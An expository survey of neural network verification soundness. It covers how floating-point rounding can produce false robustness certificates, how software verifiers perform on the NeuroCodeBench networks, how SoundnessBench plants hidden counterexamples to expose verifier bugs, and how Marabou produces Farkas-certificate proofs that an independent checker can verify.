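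Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection from rounding errors. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. Jia and Rinard then built a network to defeat it. In this network, the rival class had a constant score of 0.0000001, and CROWN concluded that one neuron always outputs zero. Rounding errors in the deployed network could raise that neuron's output above the rival's score and change the answer. The attack worked on all five implementations.

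Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own calculation. For a linear classifier, the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If software computes a slightly larger value, the certified region extends past the boundary. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched the part past the boundary for inputs that change the classification, without altering the models or the starting images. Their success rates were above 50 per cent on random linear classifiers and up to 15 per cent on an MNIST network. These figures use floating-point arithmetic to check that the distance between the starting image and the new input is within the certified radius. When the true distance had to be within that radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

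Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the floating-point error depends on the network and an attacker can enlarge it. Jin and colleagues found successful attacks even after subtracting 0.1 from the certified radius.

### A conservative method with exact arithmetic

Murray tested whether a conservative method that does no rounding of its own would be safe, by examining a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If the margin at x exceeds Lε, no input within distance ε of x can reverse the order of the two classes. Because L has to hold for all inputs, it usually overstates how fast the margin can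 change near any particular one.

The slack did not rule out false certificates. Murray found counterexamples for all three of the certifier's original networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant causes rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The gap between the computed and exact outputs grew about a millionfold, yet accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

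The added constants do not affect L, so the certifier's analysis of the network did not change. It certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent. Both counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples. The original networks were safe in practice only because their rounding errors happened to be small, which the certifier does not check.

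### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs in its actual environment.

A verifier can correctly bound the exact result of a computation and still miss the deployed program's output. Suppose a verifier adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 using intervals, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If it cancels the two large numbers first, no rounding occurs and its interval contains only 1, the exact sum. A deployed program that adds from left to right in single precision outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

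Szász and colleagues turned this gap into an attack on interval analysis, its variants and several other well-known verification methods. They built adversarial networks that detect the order or the precision of the arithmetic and behave differently depending on what they detect. A simple switch is enough to see how this can work. Let d be the sum above, so that d is 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and feed it into a neuron that computes

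ReLU(h − Kd)

where h is a signal from a hidden part of the network and K is larger than h can ever be. If d = 1, the neuron outputs zero and the hidden part has no effect. If d = 0, a positive h passes through and can change the classification. A verifier that computes d = 1 will prove that the hidden part is harmless, and the proof will be valid for the exact network. The same weights can then classify well on one machine and badly on another.

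All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. The researchers designed their networks to deceive the verifiers, so the result does not show that ordinary trained networks produce different outputs on different machines. It matters most to buyers who use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

### Allowing for the rounding

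One fix is to round the verifier's bounds outward, as in the interval example, and widen them further to allow for the network's own rounding errors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier in the ERAN toolkit that does this. It widens the terms of every sum by one floating-point step because the deployed network may add them in a different order. Its developers say this covers every rounding mode and every order of execution, but needs twice the memory and more than twice as many operations.

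Jia and Rinard point out that the guarantee still assumes the program computes sums of products directly. The Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision accelerator would require a different analysis. Szász and colleagues make the broader claim that existing sound verifiers bound only the full-precision network. Murray, however, considers the ERAN methods sound for floating-point execution, provided the analysis matches the precision of the deployed network.

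The margin added for rounding error can also be too large for verification to succeed. Murray ran GPUPoly's float32 mode on five image classifiers. It verified 90.46 per cent of the test images as both robust and correctly classified on the MNIST network, but at most 0.02 per cent on each of the other four. The float64 mode lost nothing to rounding, but it certifies a network that runs in float64.

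Murray's own repair adds up the possible errors and subtracts them from the margin once:

m̂(x) − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes at x. The exact margin at x may be smaller by up to E_centre. Moving to another input within distance ε can reduce the exact margin by up to Lε, and the margin computed there may be up to a further E_ball lower. If m̂(x) minus these three amounts is positive for every rival class, no input within distance ε changes the network's answer. E_centre and E_ball come from carrying the any-order bound forward layer by layer, and a separate check excludes numbers too large for the format.

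In float32, this check certified 95.50 per cent of the MNIST test images, against 95.74 per cent under exact arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12 per cent under exact arithmetic to 18.90 per cent in float32. Also running the network in float64, and measuring part of the error instead of assuming the worst case, raised this to 32.95 per cent. The method rejected all the false certificates on the altered networks, but only because it certified nothing on them. In 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing on any network. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the machine-checked version covers only one sequential order of summation. The certifier that produced these figures is a separate Python program without a correctness proof.

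### Removing the variation

Developers can instead force every machine to perform the same operations in the same order. A proof then needs to cover only one sequence of roundings. Some libraries provide reproducible operations, and other methods log rounding decisions so that another graphics processor can replay them exactly. According to *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations without identical hardware, both approaches slow computation and take engineering effort. The proof also stops applying if a software update changes the order of operations.

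Another option is to choose numbers for which rounding errors can't build up. In a quantised network, weights and signals can take only a limited set of evenly spaced values. Jia and Rinard give a condition under which the software can remove its own rounding errors. Suppose all signals and weights are multiples of 1/8. Their products, and therefore the exact sums of those products, are multiples of 1/64. If the program's total error is always below 1/128, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/64 recovers the exact value, whatever order the terms were added in. Integer arithmetic gives exact sums without this rounding step, as long as no sum exceeds the largest available integer.

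In the extreme case of binarised networks, whose weights and signals take only two values, verifiers can be both sound and complete for the deployed program. But quantising a trained network changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the quantised version. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training much less for binarised networks than for ordinary ones.

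### What the tools claim

Claims of floating-point soundness differ in whose rounding they cover. The following overview relies mainly on Murray's survey of the field.

| Tool | Rounding covered | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, nnenum | None | Exact real arithmetic assumed |
| Certifier by Tobler and colleagues | Its own calculation, by avoiding rounding | Network in exact real arithmetic |
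| PyRAT | Its own calculation, by outward rounding | Verifier runs on ordinary processors |
| GPUPoly | Its own and the network's | Float32 or float64, matching the analysis, with direct sums in any order |
| Murray's certifier | Its own and the network's | Dense ReLU networks in standard floating point, rounding to nearest, with sums in any order |

Murray's guarantee doesn't cover operations that the software merges into one, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators, which are common where speed matters. Published results for FMIPVerify, another verifier that accounts for the network's rounding, cover only much smaller networks that read 7-by-7-pixel images. Manino and colleagues instead write the network as a C program. The code specifies the number format and the order of operations, which common exchange formats for neural networks leave open, so a software verifier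 can analyse those operations directly.

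## Verifying the code of a neural network with software verifiers

A software verifier reads program code and tries to prove that no input can make the program violate a stated property. It follows the number formats of the programming language, so it takes rounding into account. It can also check for faults that a mathematical function cannot have, such as reading past the end of an array. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, point out that such faults can make a network produce wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system it runs on. Engineers already use software verifiers on large industrial programs, but neural network code has turned out to be much harder to verify.

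### From an exchange file to C code

Developers often store a trained network in ONNX, an exchange format that lists the network's operations and weights but does not fix the order in which a neuron adds up its weighted inputs. Manino and colleagues use onnx2c, which converts ONNX files into plain C for microcontrollers. The C code stores the weights in tables of constants and computes each layer with ordinary arithmetic in a fixed order. For some networks they use a similar converter, keras2c. They avoid the mainstream libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow because these behave inconsistently across computing platforms. A proof about the generated C code therefore applies to a device running that code, but not to the same network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor.

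The specification becomes a short main program, which software engineers call a harness. Take the one-neuron network max(0, 2x + 1) and suppose that for every x from −1 up to, but not including, 1, the output must be less than 3. A harness for this specification looks as follows:

```c
float network(float x) {
  float z = 2.0f * x + 1.0f;
  return z > 0.0f ? z : 0.0f;
}

int main() {
  float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();        // any float32 value
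  __VERIFIER_assume(x >= -1.0f && x < 1.0f);  // precondition
  float y = network(x);
  if (!(y < 3.0f)) reach_error();             // postcondition violated
  return 0;
}
```

The first `__VERIFIER` function stands for an arbitrary input, and the second discards every run that breaks the precondition. The verifier must decide whether any remaining run can reach the call to `reach_error`. These conventions come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, so many tools can read the same file.

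Harnesses for larger networks have the same structure. In one of Manino and colleagues' tasks, the harness creates 21 inputs between 0 and 1 and passes them to a network with a 168-by-21 table of weights. A build script merges the harness, the network and any libraries into a single C file.

### From C code to a formula

CBMC and ESBMC, two widely used verifiers for C, rely on bounded model checking. They first unroll the loops, so a loop that runs three times becomes three copies of its body. They then give each intermediate result its own name, which turns the program into a list of equations. According to *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023), ESBMC simplifies this list by inserting known constants and deleting instructions it does not need.

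For the harness above, the result is

x ≥ −1 ∧ x < 1 ∧ z = (2 ⊗ x) ⊕ 1 ∧ y = max(0, z) ∧ ¬(y < 3)

The circled signs stand for float32 operations, which round their results. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) gives the general pattern as C ∧ ¬P, where C describes the program and P is the property. The verifier passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Any such values describe a run that violates the property. If there are none, the property holds for every run the formula covers.

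In exact arithmetic the example has no solution, because x < 1 implies 2x + 1 < 3. In float32 it has exactly one, the largest number below 1, which is about 0.99999994. Doubling it is exact and gives 1.99999988. Adding 1 gives 2.99999988, which lies halfway between two float32 numbers, and the tie rule rounds it up to 3. The precondition allows about 2.1 billion float32 values, so random testing would almost certainly miss this one. If the postcondition is y ≤ 3 instead, the formula has no solution and the verifier can report a proof.

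Solvers can reason about floating-point numbers with built-in rules for floating-point operations, or they can expand every operation into a logical circuit over individual bits. A survey of ESBMC's development, *ESBMC* (2026), reports that the built-in rules worked better on numerical programs for embedded devices. Either way, the formula describes the program's arithmetic exactly, without the slack that bound propagation introduces. This precision takes a lot of computation. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers by long multiplication takes 576 one-bit products, and a network needs at least one multiplication for most of its weights.

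"Bounded" refers to the limit on loop unrolling. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains that if the formula has a solution, the property is false. If it has no solution, the verdict is true only if the verifier has unrolled every loop completely, and otherwise it is unknown. CBMC has an option that checks whether the unrolling is complete. Without this check, according to *CBMC* (2023), the tool may only be useful for finding bugs, not for proving their absence. The loops inside an ordinary network run a fixed number of times, determined by the layer sizes, so complete unrolling is possible in principle. The main loop of a controller, which calls the network at every time step, usually has no such limit, so checking its first hundred steps would not prove that the property holds at the next one.

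### Tasks with known answers

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure how well these tools work on networks. The first version of NeuroCodeBench, released in 2023, had 607 such tasks in six categories. Manino and colleagues expanded it to 912 tasks in nine categories for NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The property to be checked is true in 450 tasks ("safe") and false in the other 462 ("unsafe"). The tasks range in size from a single mathematical function, such as the exponential, to a network of about 170,000 parameters.

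When a task has one float32 input, a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Manino and colleagues used this kind of brute force for mathematical functions and activation functions. For 16 networks trained to approximate a polynomial, they tried every float32 value between −2 and 3.

Other tasks are built so that their answers are known. One group consists of logic puzzles translated into ReLU networks. Manino and colleagues made solvable puzzles by picking a solution first and adding only clauses that agree with it. They made unsolvable ones by starting from a contradiction, "a" and "not a", and repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer ones. For example, "a" becomes "a or b" and "a or not b", which together mean the same as "a", so the puzzle stays unsolvable.

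Two further groups rely on known properties of the architecture. The output of a Lipschitz-bounded network cannot change by more than its input does, which gives a guaranteed range around any computed output. Hopfield networks restore flipped signs in a list of +1s and −1s. In these networks, raising an input never lowers an output, so running the two extreme inputs gives limits on the outputs for all the others. Both arguments hold for exact arithmetic, but half of the Hopfield networks use SoftSign, whose float32 version sometimes decreases as its input increases, so rounding could in principle make a label wrong.

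The remaining 331 tasks come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP. They include neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole, fly in formation or dock a spacecraft. Manino and colleagues confirmed the unsafe labels by running the known counterexamples through the new C code. They removed two of the 208 unsafe tasks because none of the counterexamples still worked. They could not confirm the 125 safe labels this way. Those labels are based on network verifiers that model the network with real numbers, so they do not establish that the C program is safe.

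### Results of eight verifiers

Manino and colleagues ran each of eight software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time, 15 gigabytes of memory and four processor cores per task. They used the versions and settings the developers had submitted to SV-COMP 2024. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of tasks and a wrong one on 3 per cent. On the rest, they ran out of time or memory, reported an error or returned "unknown".

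| Verifier | Correct: safe | Correct: unsafe | False proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

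CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts, almost half of the total for all eight tools, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Everyone who wrote the comparison is involved in developing ESBMC, though they ran the tool unchanged, as an outside user would. About two thirds of the tasks had been public since 2023, so every team had time to prepare for them.

CBMC gives a full counterexample with each alarm, so a developer can detect a false alarm by running the program on the counterexample. False proofs are more dangerous than false alarms, and only PeSCo produced them. All ten were for networks built from logic puzzles.

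CBMC's 305 correct alarms may also overstate its ability. Manino and colleagues compared each verdict with the known answer but did not require a working counterexample, so a tool could be right by luck. When CBMC reported a violation, it was right 72 per cent of the time, on a benchmark where 51 per cent of the tasks are unsafe. Almost all wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds.

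SV-COMP's scoring discourages guessing. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* by Beyer and Strejček (2026), a verifier gets 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct alarm, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof. Under these rules, ESBMC would score 238 points and CBMC −1,499 for the verdicts in the table.

### Functions without a fixed definition

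Most of CBMC's false alarms come from calls to C's mathematical library, which many activation functions use to compute, for example, an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of the library's functions to each implementation. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, specifies correct rounding for such functions but only recommends them, so a language need not comply. A verifier therefore has no exact definition of the result of a call such as `tanhf(x)`.

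The tools handle this differently. 2LS returns "unknown" as soon as it detects such a function, and CPAChecker reports an unsupported feature. CBMC usually lets the function return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This can create behaviour that no real library has. For example, if a verifier allows `tanhf(x)` to be 7, it will wrongly report that the hyperbolic tangent can exceed 1.

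An obvious remedy is to give the verifier the library's source code. Manino and colleagues tried this with MUSL, a standard C library whose mathematical functions have small rounding errors, and with CORE-MATH, which aims for correct rounding and uses formally verified algorithms. Only 180 of the 912 tasks call the mathematical functions.

With MUSL, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. CBMC's correct verdicts fell from 371 to 354, while Pinaka's rose from 115 to 123. ESBMC, which already uses parts of MUSL internally, dropped to 147 correct verdicts and produced three false alarms. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, including 27 false proofs. UAutomizer, DIVINE and 2LS returned "unknown" on all 912 tasks. Across all eight tools, wrong verdicts fell from 225 to 95 and correct ones from 793 to 716. With CORE-MATH, the totals were 103 wrong and 718 correct.

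Including the source code removes the ambiguity but gives the solver more work, because it replaces a single call with a whole routine. CORE-MATH often computes in double precision and then rounds the result to lower precision, which Manino and colleagues suspect makes the library harder for some tools to verify. The proof also applies only to that library, so it does not cover a device that uses a different implementation of the hyperbolic tangent.

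CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on the logic-puzzle networks, which contain only ReLUs and call none of these library functions, so the library is not the cause of every error. When Manino and colleagues ran the inputs CBMC reported, the outputs satisfied the specification.

### How performance falls with size

The next table shows the average share of tasks that a verifier answered correctly or wrongly in each category, without added library code.

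| Category | Tasks | Source of the answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural layers | 86 | Construction | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | Brute force | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | Brute force | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | Construction | 9.8% | 0% |
| Logic-puzzle networks (SAT ReLU) | 96 | Construction | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | Brute force | 6.6% | 0% |
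| Hopfield networks | 80 | Construction | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning controllers | 296 | VNN-COMP 2022 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | VNN-COMP 2022 | 0% | 0% |

The single layers are the easiest category, but they have only 2 to 10 values each, which makes them far smaller than a useful network. The rate falls below 10 per cent for whole networks. The controllers have only 128 to 512 neurons, and CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the 296 questions about them. It solved 80. No tool solved any question about the probability-density networks, which estimate where a moving system is likely to be.

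On the logic-puzzle networks, ESBMC solved only the smallest tasks. It solved all 12 with five variables, whose networks have at most 322 parameters, four of the 12 with eight variables, and none of the larger ones, which go up to 144 variables. Several network verifiers settled every SAT ReLU question in VNN-COMP, on networks built in much the same way with up to 100 variables. The networks, hardware and time limits were different, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. The gap exists partly because exact floating-point reasoning takes more computation, and partly because network verifiers exploit the structure of a network, which a general tool processes only as a long list of instructions.

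On networks above about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC used almost no memory before it ran out of time. Manino and colleagues attribute such drops in memory use to the stage the tool had reached. Building the formula from the program typically needs less memory than solving it, so ESBMC may have timed out on these networks before it started solving.

ESBMC solved only six of the 96 polynomial network tasks in the time allowed, although brute force had already settled all of them. Brute force was feasible because each network has one input, restricted to an interval of width 0.1. It becomes infeasible with more inputs, since two float32 inputs already have about 18 quintillion combinations.

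False properties are generally easier to decide, because one counterexample is enough. On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks, ten of them on networks with four-neuron layers, the smallest size. On wider networks, it found a few counterexamples but proved no true properties.

### Bound propagation for code

Manino and colleagues plan to adapt two techniques from network verifiers, linear bounds and branch and bound, to floating-point code. ESBMC already has an option that computes an interval for each program variable, and *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024) examines this option for C programs in general. Plain intervals are probably too loose for deep networks.

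GPUPoly and Murray's certifier already account for rounding, but they analyze the weights under a general model of the arithmetic and don't check the program itself. They would miss a wrong array index in the C code, which a software verifier could find.

### Corrections and setbacks

In the 2023 paper that introduced the first NeuroCodeBench, six leading verifiers all gave many wrong verdicts relative to their correct ones. SV-COMP 2024 then included these tasks. Its rules let developers see the tasks and repair their tools before the competition, and most of the wrong verdicts disappeared. Developers informally told Manino and colleagues that they had made many of these repairs in direct response to the benchmark.

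The benchmark also contained mistakes. Two tasks had wrong preconditions because numbers had lost their exponents, and two others had a reversed inequality. One Hopfield task was labelled safe although its output approaches 1 without reaching it for every input. Manino and colleagues corrected these mistakes before the 2024 competition.

They also ran older and newer versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

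| ESBMC version | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from an error in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, a method that extends bounded checks to loops of any length. The 2022 version declared 584 tasks safe, but 234 of these proofs (40 per cent) were false. Nobody noticed the error until NeuroCodeBench appeared. Many of the 350 correct proofs probably came from the same faulty implementation, so the later fall in correct verdicts does not simply mean that ESBMC became less capable.

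Progress since the repair has been uneven. The 2025 version answered 231 tasks correctly but introduced ten new false proofs. The 2026 version made no errors, but it gave only 114 correct verdicts and ran out of time on the other 798 tasks. One version's results are therefore a poor guide to the next version's, so developers who rely on a software verifier need to retest each release.

SV-COMP 2026 included neural network tasks among the 1,400 varied tasks in its category for floating-point programs. *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) lists an ESBMC configuration as the category's highest scorer, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points. CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351, though no team maintained either entry.

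In many other categories, a verifier that claims a proof must also supply a correctness witness, a file that helps a second tool confirm the result. Beyer and Strejček report that SV-COMP did not support such witnesses for the floating-point category in 2026. The organisers could compare a claimed proof with the expected answer, but a new network has no expected answer.

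## Making verification results independently checkable

A counterexample is easy to check, but no number of test runs can confirm a verdict of "safe". Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so every "yes" answer has a short proof, which is the counterexample itself. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that finding equally short proofs for every "safe" verdict would prove NP = coNP, a major open problem, and might be impossible. A proof of safety can therefore be very long, even if each step is easy to check.

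Competition organisers have mostly checked results by comparing the tools' answers, but they can penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported a proof for every question in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

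### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built test networks with known counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. Many verifiers run a quick search of this kind before attempting a proof. If the search fails, the verifier has to use its proof procedure, and any report of "safe" reveals an error because a counterexample exists.

The data are synthetic. For each network, the researchers drew 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and gave each a random label. For ten of these inputs, they also picked a counterexample close to the edge of the permitted region and assigned it the other label. They planted no counterexamples for the other ten, so that developers could not assume that "safe" was always wrong.

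Training then had two conflicting aims. One part of the loss function pushed the network to misclassify the planted points, but only by a small margin, because a large error would be easier for a search to detect. The other trained it to classify correctly every altered input an attack could find. At first, training on the newest attacks kept undoing what the network had learned from earlier ones. The researchers therefore saved the attacks from the latest 300 rounds for each input and trained on all of them together.

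The researchers then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, while the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5.

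Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, with 100 seconds per question. The following counts of false proofs follow from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
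| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Hyperbolic tangent, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and replaces the values in each window with their mean. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated every window as if it moved by exactly its own width. The windows in the test networks moved by a different distance, so the library silently computed bounds for a different network. Because the two tools shared the library, their agreement was not independent confirmation. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with the quadratic programming engine of Gurobi, a commercial solver.

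The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look because most questions ended without a verdict, and a verifier that runs out of time can't produce a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also did not support the vision transformers.

VNN-COMP has since adopted the idea. For the 2025 edition, Kaulen and colleagues state that every question in the SoundnessBench category has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. Ladner and colleagues list a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, as an addition for 2026. Such tests can expose an error in a verifier, but a verifier that passes them could still be wrong the next time it returns "safe". To show that a verdict is correct, the verifier has to supply a proof with it.

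### Farkas certificates

Branch and bound reduces a verification question to many cases in which every ReLU that matters has a fixed state. In each case, a counterexample would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Suppose the list is

x + y ≤ 1
−x ≤ −1
−y ≤ −0.5

Adding the left-hand sides gives 0, because both variables cancel. Adding the right-hand sides gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. Any solution would therefore imply

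0 ≤ −0.5

which is false, so the three inequalities are incompatible and this case contains no counterexample. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, which specify how much of each inequality to add. A checker only needs to multiply and add, however complicated the search that produced the numbers. If a faulty verifier supplied 1, 1 and 2 instead, the sum would be −y ≤ −1, which is not a contradiction, and the checker would reject it.

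For a general list of inequalities Ax ≤ b, a certificate is a vector λ with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a vector of multipliers exists whenever the inequalities have no solution.

The same idea can certify a bound. Adding the first and third inequalities gives x ≤ 0.5. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver design that accepts both types of certificate only after checking them in exact fractions, so a rounding error in the search cannot lead to a false proof step.

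### Joining the cases into a proof tree

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou. They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs:

a = x₁ − x₂, p = ReLU(a), b = −2p, y = ReLU(b)

The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the specification forbids outputs between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof splits on the first ReLU, and then on the second:

```
Can y lie between 0.25 and 0.5?
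├─ First ReLU off, so a ≤ 0
│    but a = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1: contradiction
└─ First ReLU on, so p = a
     ├─ Second ReLU off, so y = 0
     │    but y ≥ 0.25: contradiction
     └─ Second ReLU on, so b ≥ 0
          but b = −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −4 + 2 = −2: contradiction
```

Each end point, or leaf, needs its own certificate. Marabou represents the network by equations and keeps the limits on each variable separately, so its certificates combine equations. For the last leaf, the relevant equations are

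x₁ − x₂ − a = 0
−b − 2p = 0
a − p = 0

Multiplied by −2, 1 and −2, the equations add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0. Within the variables' limits, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never be zero. Negative multipliers are allowed here because an equation stays true when both sides change sign.

The leaves prove the specification only if the splits cover every possibility. The checker therefore first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original verification query. At every split, it confirms that the branches are exactly the "on" and "off" states of one ReLU. As it moves down the tree, it adds each branch's equations and bounds, and at each leaf it tests the certificate. The procedure requires no division, which makes it less prone to numerical problems.

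Marabou also tightens the limits on variables during its search, often many thousands of times. A separate proof for each step would take too much space, and many steps play no part in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. Each vector shows how to derive its limit directly from the limits at the start of the case. Some deductions rely on the shape of the ReLU and cannot be written as a sum of equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records these steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows a rule on an agreed list.

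### Cost and size of the proofs

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu questions, and Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of them. The proof trees for these 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 questions, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. They passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which showed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. The "safe" results were therefore correct, even though some of the certificates contained errors.

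Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 per cent on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. For these runs, the researchers turned off the parts of Marabou's bound propagation that could not yet produce proofs. They left preprocessing on, but the proofs do not cover it because it ran before proof production began. The method handles activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU, but not the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent.

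Each question produces about 13,000 leaves on average, and each leaf can need one multiplier for every equation. If each of a network's 300 neurons contributes one equation, a proof of that size can contain about four million multipliers. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues call such proofs "extremely large" and regard their size as an obstacle to using them.

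Certificates can also help the search, because the multipliers show which assumptions each contradiction depends on. In the small tree, the certificate for the first leaf uses only the assumption that the first ReLU is off, so a verifier can rule out that assumption whatever the states of the other neurons. Isac and colleagues proposed this use in 2022, and *PICID* (2025) develops it into a method for learning from failed cases, similar in purpose to the one in NeuralSAT.

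Other verifiers find comparable evidence during their search. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers by the mathematical object they construct. The object can be a solution to the dual of a relaxed problem, a set of small regions with a bound for each, a refutation of every combination of neuron states, or an enclosure of all reachable outputs. alpha-beta-CROWN divides the problem into cases and finds a dual solution for each. A verifier may construct such an object without saving it in a form that another program can check. Zhou and colleagues noted that proof production was tied to a specific verifier, so it could not be used to audit most other tools.

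### A checker with its own proof

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program, so users had to trust that program and its floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says trust can move from a verifier to a checker only if the checker is much simpler and there are strong guarantees that it is correct. Proving a mature verifier itself correct would be nearly infeasible because it is a large library that runs on several platforms.

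Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and interactive theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). Developers can run the checker and prove theorems about the same code, so the proofs apply to the program itself rather than to a separate mathematical description of it. The new checker also avoids floating-point errors. Their 2025 paper, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, reports a full proof of certificate correctness.

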